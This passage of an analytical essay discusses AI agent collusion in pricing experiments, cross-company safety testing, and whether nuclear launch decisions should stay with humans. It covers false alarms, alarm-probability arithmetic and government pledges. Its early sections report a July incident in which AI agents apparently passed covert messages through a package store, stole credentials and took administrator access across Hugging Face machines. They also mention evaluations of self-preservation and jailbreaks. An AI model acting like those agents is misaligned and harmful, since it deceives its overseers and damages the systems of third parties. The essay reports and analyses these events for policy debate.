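If δ is 0.8, this comes to 250, so undercutting would be a mistake. If δ is 0.4, it comes to about 83, and the shop does better by taking the 100 now. The number of shops matters too. If ten shops shared the profit, each would get 10 a month, and even a shop with δ at 0.8 would value that at only 50. Drexler expects the same effect from having many AIs.

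*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a model of this general type and finds that collusion is harder to sustain when the agents differ in patience, because the impatient one has more reason to cut its price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* seems to point the other way, since mixing models from different companies did not in itself reduce collusion in its markets. DeepSeek's models took the largest share of the extra profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, but the models that did more to raise prices tended to gain less, so this ranking was reversed for raising prices. A single participant could determine how high prices were or how stable they remained.

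The two findings are compatible. Models from different companies may be equally patient and have the same instruction to maximise profit, in which case they have the same incentives despite their different names and styles. A buyer who wants AIs to check each other should therefore care more about what each one gains by speaking up than about who made it.

The pricing experiments are an imperfect analogy for a plot against overseers, because a pricing agent that keeps prices high is doing what its owner asked, at customers' expense. The experiments show that AIs can coordinate without an agreement when their instructions reward it, but not that they would coordinate against their instructions, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

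### Checks between companies

There is better evidence that organisations with separate interests can check one another. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had more information but was slower. In June its staff had traced suspicious activity to agents using the package store as a message board, but had advised that the test could continue. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, after it found that credentials in their files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

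Rival developers have also deliberately tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results on the same day. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests. Anthropic put the models in simulated situations, with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off, and looked for behaviour such as flattery, self-preservation and helping people do harm. It also measured whether the models could undermine safety tests and oversight. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind and said it would help ensure that companies keep testing models against new and challenging scenarios.

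When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, both found that models trained to reason at length, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4, resisted attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. The tests support part of Naam's argument, since two competitors looked for faults in each other's products and published the results. But people organised the tests and both companies consented, so they don't show that AIs would expose one another if left to themselves.

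The same exercise also would not have caught the model behind the July attack, which OpenAI never released. Even METR's investigators, working inside OpenAI's offices, could read that model's transcripts but not question it. Testing of unreleased models would have to begin before anything went wrong. Rivals have the strongest motive to find faults, but a company may hesitate to let them do this testing because they also have the strongest motive to copy what they see.

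Independent investigators avoid that conflict. The evaluators Amodei wants inside each company would also be outsiders rather than competitors. METR has called for independent investigations after serious incidents, to establish whether different copies of a model colluded and whether training had rewarded the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The July agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters of machines.

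## The case for keeping nuclear launch decisions with humans

The simplest reason for keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions is that a mistaken launch can't be undone, because nobody can recall or disarm a US missile in flight. By contrast, OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face could replace the credentials they had stolen. The argument also depends on a mistaken launch being worse than a mistaken decision to wait, which is true at least for a country whose weapons would survive an attack. A president who launches in response to a false warning starts a nuclear war. If he waits and the attack turns out to be real, the United States may lose its land-based missiles, but its submarines at sea can still retaliate.

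But a president's mistaken order would be just as final as a computer's. Because a launch can't be undone, whoever decides must almost never be wrong. That doesn't by itself show that people are less likely to be wrong than machines. The main evidence that they have been comes from the history of false alarms.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon all showed a Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. The press heard that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, attributes the alert to software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers and somehow reached the live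 display. NORAD (1980) told the Air Force that a review board had spent four months on the incident, but NORAD's commander still wasn't sure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

The officers knew that the satellites and radars had registered no launches, although the screens didn't show this. NORAD staff later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought a false alarm very likely almost from the start. They had also asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds.

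The next year's false alarms began in a safety check. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command posts a count of incoming missiles, normally 000, to confirm that the lines were working. On 3 June 1980, some of the zeros turned into twos, probably because of a faulty 46-cent chip. At about 2:25 a.m., Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, according to the U.S. Senate report by Hart and Barry Goldwater. Bomber crews still went to their aircraft and started the engines. Later the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already hit the United States.

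By then every command post was convinced that the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless called a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in senior commanders, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. According to the Senate report, the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The alarm lasted 33 minutes. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the fault recurred and bomber crews started their engines again. This time officers avoided a Threat Assessment Conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

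The best-known story from these years comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. At three in the morning an aide, William Odom, phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The June alarm came at the right hour, and its fault produced numbers made of twos and zeros, which fits 2,200 but not 250.

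People also disagree about how dangerous the alarms were. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, assured Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of irretrievable action. The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks this was too optimistic, because jumpier officers might have launched the bombers if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or if relations had been worse. The GAO, Congress's auditor, shared some of his concern. Its report *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* criticises poor management and inadequate computers, and in 1985 the GAO testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Replacing the chip and fixing the test procedures and facilities had cost more than $16 million.

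### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker near Moscow that checked alarms from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported one US missile launch, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) concluded in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, a US missile base in Montana and the sun had probably lined up, so that high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's heat sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce background light, but that night the angle greatly increased it.

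Petrov expected a real American attack to be massive, but the system had reported only five missiles, and radar hadn't confirmed them. Chatham House adds that he had spent weeks debugging the system's main computer. The reliability rating made him more suspicious, because he didn't think the system could be that certain under those conditions. He reported a false alarm, but later said his confidence had been "only 50/50", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). He told the BBC's Russian Service that nobody would have objected if he had reported an attack.

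It is less clear whether he prevented a war. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* states that Soviet protocol would have been to retaliate. Chatham House also thinks the alarm could very easily have ended in nuclear war. It says a different report from Petrov could have led to a preliminary command, which would have prepared the chain of command to pass on a launch order. But officers at several higher levels would also have assessed the alarm. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces and one of the three who traced the alarm to sunlight, says the standard procedure was to wait for actual nuclear explosions on home territory. If so, a false alarm from satellites could not have caused a launch by itself. Petrov was still right to report a false alarm, and he couldn't have known what would happen if he reported an attack.

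By 1995 the Cold War was over, and relations between Russia and the United States were fairly friendly. On 25 January that year, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. It set off an alarm in Russia because on radar it looked like a Trident, a US submarine-launched missile. A single Trident could have started a surprise attack by exploding high up and blinding the radars. Norway had written to Russia and other neighbours a month earlier to warn them of the launch, but the letter apparently never reached the radar operators. Within minutes, the operators had tracked the rocket far enough to see that it was heading away from Russia.

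Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects the very different accounts that followed. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", because President Yeltsin had opened the briefcase used to authorise a launch. Podvig rates it 3 out of 10. He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin, and thinks it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. They had a motive, since the war in Chechnya had made Russia's army look weak and the air defence forces were trying to stop a rival service from taking over the warning system.

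Sources disagree about whether people or computers made the error. Chatham House says the warning system worked properly and people misread it. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, says the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile. In either case, the people handling the warning didn't have a letter that Russia had already received, and an AI connected to the radars wouldn't have had it either.

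### Why most alarms would be false

Real attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system would mostly give false alarms. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. These figures are illustrative. Over a million days there would be about one real attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is real is:

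(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098

About 99 in 100 alarms would therefore be false. This share depends mainly on how often the system gives false alarms and how likely an attack was to begin with. Detecting every attack, instead of 99 per cent of them, would change it very little. The table compares a quiet day with a day in a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand.

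| False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real, quiet day | Chance that an alarm is real, crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| One day in 100 | 0.01% | 9% |
| One day in 10,000 | 1% | 91% |
| One day in 1,000,000 | 50% | 99.9% |

One false alarm in 10,000 days is one every 27 years. In 1979 and 1980, computer faults led US forces to take alert measures on three days, about 40 times that rate. Crises may also produce more false alarms, because armies hold exercises, move missiles and jam each other's sensors. If the rate rose from one day in 10,000 to one in 100, an alarm during the crisis would have only a 9 per cent chance of being real, even though people would have good reason to take it more seriously than usual.

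A second source of evidence helps a great deal if it is independent. On a quiet day, an alarm might have a 1 per cent chance of being real. If an independent radar also detected 99 per cent of attacks and gave a false alarm on one day in 100, its confirmation would raise that chance to about 50 per cent, which would still be a terrible basis for launching nuclear weapons.

This is an argument against anyone, human or AI, acting on an alarm alone, and a computer could apply the formula more consistently than an adviser who had just woken up. But nobody knows the true chance of an attack, which depends more on politics than on sensor readings. Petrov was in effect estimating that chance when he felt that the United States would not attack in this way.

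### No wars to learn from

An AI that helps doctors read X-rays can learn from millions of images and from what later happened to the patients, but there is no comparable data on nuclear war. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only in 1945, against a country that had none, and no two nuclear powers have ever exchanged nuclear strikes. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, cautions that an AI warning system might therefore fail in a real attack. Developers could train it on simulated wars, but simulations contain their designers' guesses about how leaders behave.

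People have no experience of nuclear war either, but they can reason about a new situation from what they know about other things, as Petrov did. This advantage is smaller than it once was, because a language model trained on history and strategy could also point out that five missiles make an odd first strike. Chatham House notes that programmers could give a warning system a rule about the number of missiles, but that they couldn't foresee every situation that would need such a rule.

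Most of the available data also come from peacetime. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) describes the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. The same event can mean different things in peacetime and in a crisis. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from a site in the Kurile Islands. This was not unusual, but one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so commanders held a Threat Assessment Conference, as Odom told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). An AI that had seen hundreds of harmless tests might learn to ignore such a launch, and so miss an attack that a country hid among its tests. If its developers made it more cautious, it would give more false alarms.

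### Deception and opaque reasoning

Clouds and faulty chips have caused false alarms by accident, but an enemy might cause one deliberately. After the 1980 alarms, Hart and Goldwater worried that an adversary could feed stray data into the US warning system until its operators no longer knew what to believe. A more ambitious attacker could make a country believe it was under threat when it wasn't, or hide a real attack. If software made the launch decision, deceiving the software would be enough to start a war, and a third country or a terrorist group might have reason to try.

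People can be fooled too, but they can look for evidence outside the system, for example by phoning a radar station or asking whether the supposed attacker's president is abroad on a visit. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 alarm for a real attack. That is true if the AI received only the faulty computer's output, but an AI with its own connection to the satellites and radars could have made the same comparison the officers did, and more quickly.

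AI's opacity makes its mistakes harder to catch. Older software follows rules that an engineer can read, whereas an AI model's conclusion comes from weights that mean nothing to the person looking at them. An officer with ten minutes can't examine them. People who work in nuclear command already face this problem. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

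Human judgement is also opaque. Petrov described a gut feeling, and Chatham House suggests that he may have settled on an interpretation without being aware of choosing it. But his superiors could question him and check his answers about the number of missiles and the missing radar data. A language model can also give reasons, but they may not be the ones that produced its answer. The same is true of people, so opacity is a reason to demand evidence from both.

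### Someone to answer for the decision

Supporters of human control also argue that somebody must be responsible for a decision that could kill millions of people. If a president makes the decision, it is clear who gave the order. A government can't put software on trial, and if a launch by an AI system went wrong, the developers, the officers who installed the system and the leaders who approved it could all blame each other.

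Making a person responsible for a launch is useful mainly beforehand, because someone who will have to live with the decision has a reason to hesitate. Punishment after a nuclear war might not mean much, since there might be no courts left. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* says that wisdom, compassion and mercy have a place in the decision, and that people who feel no horror at nuclear war are probably the wrong ones to make it. This is a moral argument, so no test of a warning system could refute it. It also depends on the leader being able to feel that horror, so it is stronger for some leaders than for others.

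Responsibility can also discourage good judgement. Petrov believed the officials who investigated the incident had tried to make him a scapegoat. He later said if they had decorated him, someone else would have had to take the blame, above all the scientists who had received billions to develop the system. An officer who had seen this might pass the next alarm on and leave others to judge it.

### People make mistakes too

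Twenty-five days before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed off course because of a mistake with its autopilot. Ground controllers had been tracking a US reconnaissance plane, lost it, and picked up the airliner instead. A fighter pilot reported that the aircraft had flashing lights, which a spy plane probably would not have used, but his commanders ordered him to fire. All 269 people on board died. Humans made this decision with an eyewitness beside the aircraft, and they got it wrong largely because they were expecting an intruder.

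People also made many errors during the false alarms. Brzezinski, alone at night, had decided to retaliate before he had confirmation. On 6 June 1980, Strategic Air Command sent crews to their bombers because of a fault it had encountered three days earlier, and it took 17 minutes to stand them down. Another time, a warning system reported a missile from a submarine off Oregon. Odom called the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*. Fear may make people more careful about killing millions, but it does not make them better at reading a radar display. Automation bias may also lead them to trust a screen they should question.

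The human record is also less impressive than it looks. According to the Senate report, US command posts held more than 3,000 conferences about possible missile launches in 1979 and 1980, and judged fewer than 100 a year to be a potential threat to North America. None led to a nuclear launch. But even 200 threatening cases without a disaster would be too few to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a disaster rate of one in 70. Officers and their sensors also produced these successes. By 1980 nobody had ever called the highest type of conference, which brings in the president, so the record provides almost no evidence of how well a president would decide.

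### If AI became more accurate

Better AI would most directly weaken the argument from false alarms. It might recognise sunlight on clouds, which Soviet software mistook for missiles. Messmer thinks that AI in warning systems could also give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. If AI could judge political context as well as an experienced officer, the difference between peacetime and crisis would matter less.

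The lack of data would still limit what anyone can know about the AI's accuracy. To be 95 per cent confident that a system gives a false alarm on no more than one day in a million, its developers would need about three million days of operation without a false alarm, which is more than 8,000 years. They could simulate that many days much faster, but they could not be sure that a real crisis would resemble the simulations.

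An AI whose decisions people can't explain would be easier to accept if it had a long record of success. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see its effects in many patients. Nobody can collect a record like that for launch decisions. Even a system that does very well on ordinary data may fail when someone who has studied it tries to fool it.

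If a machine were known to make fewer mistakes than a president, the fact that nobody can undo a launch would be a reason to let the machine decide. The case for human authority would then depend mostly on responsibility, which could still be a strong argument because the decision to launch isn't only about facts. Even a president who knew for certain that missiles were coming would have to choose whether to kill millions of people in return, possibly when this could no longer save anyone. A government could make that choice in advance and leave a machine to carry it out, but it would be choosing before it knew who had attacked, why, or how much was left to protect.

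## What governments have promised about AI and nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control of nuclear weapons, but none has signed a treaty that requires it. They made these promises in working papers, policy reviews, speeches and a joint statement by two presidents, and the promises are not all the same.

In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security recommended that the main powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a similar promise in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, later said the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won’t Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. China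 joined the United States in a narrower statement in November 2024, and Russia described its own policy in 2026.

The table gives the main promises in wording collected by the Arms Control Association. The Russian wording is an unofficial translation.

| State | Date | Wording | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | National strategy | Nuclear weapons in general |
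| US, UK and France | August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Political promise | Warning, advice and carrying out the order |
| US | October 2022 | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Policy of one administration | The same, for starting or ending nuclear use |
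| US and China | November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement by two leaders | The decision |
| US Congress | December 2024 | "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in a statute | Carrying out the order |
| Pakistan | 2025 | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Submission to the UN | The decision |
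| China | November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Government white paper | Weapons in general |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Statement to a UN-backed forum | The decision |
| US | May 2026 | "in all cases – a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing" the president's decisions | Policy of one administration | Warning, advice and carrying out the order |
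| Russia | 2026 | Human judgement and involvement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report | Nuclear weapons in general |

Pakistan's statement is less direct than India's. It supports a principle that other states have adopted and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. But Pakistan also endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, as did the United States, Britain and France. The blueprint repeats the wording of the 2022 paper, so Pakistan has accepted the broader promise.

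Israel and North Korea are the two nuclear-armed states missing from the association's list. Israel has never officially acknowledged that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly explain in public who may launch them. North Korea's 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces, but it also calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't specify that a machine would launch the strike, so this may only mean that officers have standing orders to fire.

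The United States, Russia and France each restated their position in reports for the 2026 NPT Review Conference, though France only referred back to the 2022 paper. The conference did not settle what human control means in practice. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association still found no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations. The major nuclear powers were also not holding active discussions on how to apply or enforce the principle.

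### The decision and everything around it

If software judged whether an attack was real, recommended a strike and transmitted the order, and the president only had to approve the recommendation, the decision would still be under human control, as Biden and Xi promised in 2024. But this arrangement would break the 2022 promise of human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision, because software alone would handle every step before and after the president's approval.

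The false alarms of the Cold War show why this difference matters. Stanislav Petrov and the American officers who checked the missile counts of June 1980 informed launch decisions but had no authority to make them. A government could replace all of them with software without breaking the promise that Biden and Xi made, but the 2022 wording would require it to keep people in those jobs if their work counted as critical.

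Nobody has defined "critical", however. Computers have processed warning data for decades, and no officer examines every satellite reading before it reaches a screen. A strict government might require a person to check any information that could change the president's mind, while a less strict one might only require an officer to see the final summary. "Involvement" is also vague. An officer who always accepts the computer's conclusion is involved in some sense, so a government might keep its promise even if that officer is not a useful check.

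The broader promise also doesn't ban AI from warning or planning, but it requires a person to take part. Chris McGuire prefers to use AI in early warning and leave the decision to the president, which would be compatible with both wordings as long as human analysts stayed in the warning centres.

The Trump administration's promise of May 2026 differs slightly from Biden's. Biden's posture review required a human in the loop for all critical actions, whereas the newer text requires one "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. One person somewhere in the warning process might satisfy the newer wording but not Biden's. The change could be a simple abridgement, and the Arms Control Association treats the newer text as a reaffirmation of the same policy. Only a more detailed document would show whether the administration meant to change anything.

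Both US versions of the promise apply to ending nuclear use as well as starting it. This is sensible because a president who had agreed to a ceasefire would need people able to pass on the order to stop. A promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons doesn't clearly cover ending their use.

The narrower wording was probably easier for Biden and Xi to agree on because it left each military free to build its warning systems as it liked. They also gave up little by promising to keep the most important decision for themselves, since few leaders want to hand their own power to a machine. A promise to keep people in warning centres would be better evidence of restraint, because it could require a government to turn down a faster or cheaper system.

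### American law and Pentagon rules

A president can change most of the US promises without asking Congress. The 2022 posture review set out one administration's policy, and the next was free to drop it. Congress made the principle somewhat more durable in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which states that the use of AI "should not compromise" several nuclear safeguards. These include the need for "positive human actions", such as turning a launch key, when carrying out the president's decisions.

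Section 1638 is weaker than it may sound, because Congress called the sentence a statement of policy and wrote "should not" where a prohibition would normally use "shall not". The part about human action also concerns what happens after the president has decided. Congress assumed the president would make that decision, which is reasonable under present US practice, but it didn't say what part AI may play in forming his view of an attack.

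The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, introduced in April 2023 by Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House of Representatives, would have gone further. It would have banned federal spending on a nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control, and on using such a weapon to select targets for a nuclear launch. A spending ban is a practical way for Congress to stop a project, because the Pentagon can't lawfully pay for it. But Congress didn't pass the bill, and its main prohibition wouldn't have covered an AI system that only advised the president.

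The Pentagon issued its more general rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. "Appropriate" may mean approving each target in one case and setting a weapon's limits in advance in another, so the directive does not require a human in the loop, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. The Pentagon can also revise the directive on its own, which makes it easier to change than a statute.

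In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two more bills, one on human responsibility for defence systems and the other on preparing troops to work with AI. According to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, the bills aim to preserve human judgement and accountability in the military and to protect people's skills as AI takes over more of their work. Protecting skills matters for nuclear warning because an officer who can no longer read the sensor data can't tell when a summary of it is wrong. Congress had passed neither bill by late November.

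The Pentagon was meanwhile expanding its use of autonomous systems. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to build up the military's AI and drones. This expansion doesn't contradict the promises on nuclear weapons, which don't cover conventional weapons, but it means more of the military will become accustomed to machines that act with less supervision.

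### Resolution 80/23

In 2025 Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 states voted for it and 9 against, with 44 abstentions.

The full text is in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons altogether. This is broader than the promise by Biden and Xi, since it applies to the systems as well as the decision. The Assembly also made three practical requests or arrangements:

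- Nuclear-armed states that haven't done so should publish policies to ensure that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They should voluntarily tell other states how they put those policies into practice, where national security allows.
- States should develop common understandings and confidence-building measures through existing disarmament bodies.
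- The Assembly would put the subject on the agenda for its next annual session, in 2026.

In the preamble, the Assembly worried that AI could not only launch missiles by itself but also distort the information leaders receive, shorten the time they have to respond, or produce hallucinations, which are false outputs presented as fact. It quoted both earlier promises, attributing the narrower one to China and the United States and the broader one to France and Britain, but didn't mention that the United States had also joined the broader one.

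No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises the reasons most of them gave.

| State | Vote | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France | Against | The text left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
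| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the other recognised nuclear powers |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out other nuclear risks from AI, and differences in how states manage and disclose their systems |
| India | Abstained | No reason recorded |
| Israel and North Korea | Against | No reason recorded |

Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic cast the other three votes against. Six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed, though four of those six had already endorsed some form of human control.

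France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of Britain, France and the United States, describes the NPT as the foundation for a world without nuclear weapons. The three countries' complaint about benefits is partly accurate, because the Assembly acknowledged only that AI might help with disarmament, for example by making it easier to verify that states are getting rid of weapons. It didn't mention that AI might recognise a false alarm. But the resolution wouldn't stop anyone from using AI for that purpose, since it explicitly allows for command systems that include AI and asks that people remain in control of them.

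Some supporters had the opposite concern, that rules for nuclear weapons might make the weapons seem acceptable. Zimbabwe (2025) said its vote did not give anyone licence to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. This concern helps explain why the Assembly repeatedly said human control was needed "pending the total elimination" of the weapons. That language may have won votes from countries without nuclear weapons, but it also tied a fairly modest safety measure to a goal that the nuclear powers are in no hurry to reach.

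The same day, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against. Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained, which suggests that they objected specifically to the nuclear text. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, but this time its delegates objected to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

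The broader resolution led to a meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first gathering under UN auspices on military AI and its implications for international security. The UN called it an "informal exchange", so its purpose was to share views, not to negotiate a treaty.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In Washington that September, they had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, they had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. These measures might help the two governments resolve a misunderstanding, but they don't limit what either government lets AI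 do.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, claimed in a CNBC interview on 20 November that there was a new agreement on military AI. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the Trump administration's term for AI, short for "super intelligence". He added that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his remarks.

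Bessent didn't mention nuclear weapons in these remarks, but the agreement he described would cover a nuclear strike, which is plainly a major military action. However, "involved" is weaker than "control", the word in the 2024 statement. A person might count as involved if they could interrupt an automatic launch, or if they had switched the system on a week earlier. His first sentence also covers any military decision, while the other two cover only major actions or operations, and a military would need to know which rule applied.

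VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The closest is the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), in which Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to make sure AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent said, but it is a recommendation and doesn't mention military decisions. Trump announced separately that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

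On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin. The three leaders issued a four-point joint declaration, which Global Times printed in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the last point, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration doesn't mention AI, but the new dialogue could take up the subject, and it would include Russia, unlike the agreement Bessent described.

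Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Until either government publishes the terms, the 2024 statement remains the clearer promise about nuclear weapons, though the agreement Bessent described would cover much more.

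### Why states decline binding rules

The nuclear powers voted against or abstained on a resolution that wasn't legally binding, and they would have stronger reasons to resist a treaty. Mennesson and Harjani think these states wanted to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. Other countries could later cite it and ask them for evidence that they were complying.

In December 2024 Russia told the UN that human control was an important limit on military AI, but it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear definition in international law. It also objected to "predictability" and "reliability". This is a fair criticism of much of the wording that governments use, including "critical" and "involved", but a weaker reason to reject all rules. States could agree, for example, that nobody may build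 a system able to issue a valid launch order without a new order from an authorised person. The meaning of that rule would be fairly clear, though it would leave out most of the difficult questions about warning and advice.

Russia's preference for talks among the nuclear powers is also reasonable in principle, since those powers know how their own systems work. But the Arms Control Association found no such talks under way in July 2026. If Russia wants such talks to come before any UN discussion, it could raise the subject in the dialogue promised in Shenzhen.

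The United States has objected to international rules on AI more generally. Explaining its vote on the broader military resolution, it said that deciding AI's future at the UN would be a "gross violation of national sovereignty" and would stifle innovation (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*). Trump repeated his opposition to "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen, though after the summit he said he was open to moderate rules for safety. The innovation argument has some force against rules for military AI as a whole, because the same models may have civilian uses, but very little against a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, which would take no product off the market. Bessent seemed to accept this when he said that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition.

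Pakistan's concern about disclosure may be harder to answer. A country with a small arsenal may depend on an enemy not knowing how its orders travel or who can give them. Publishing these details to prove that people are in control could make its command system easier to attack. The Assembly tried to allow for this by making information sharing voluntary and subject to national security. That makes the request easier to accept, but it also lets a state withhold whatever would show whether it had complied. Verifying a treaty would raise the same problem.

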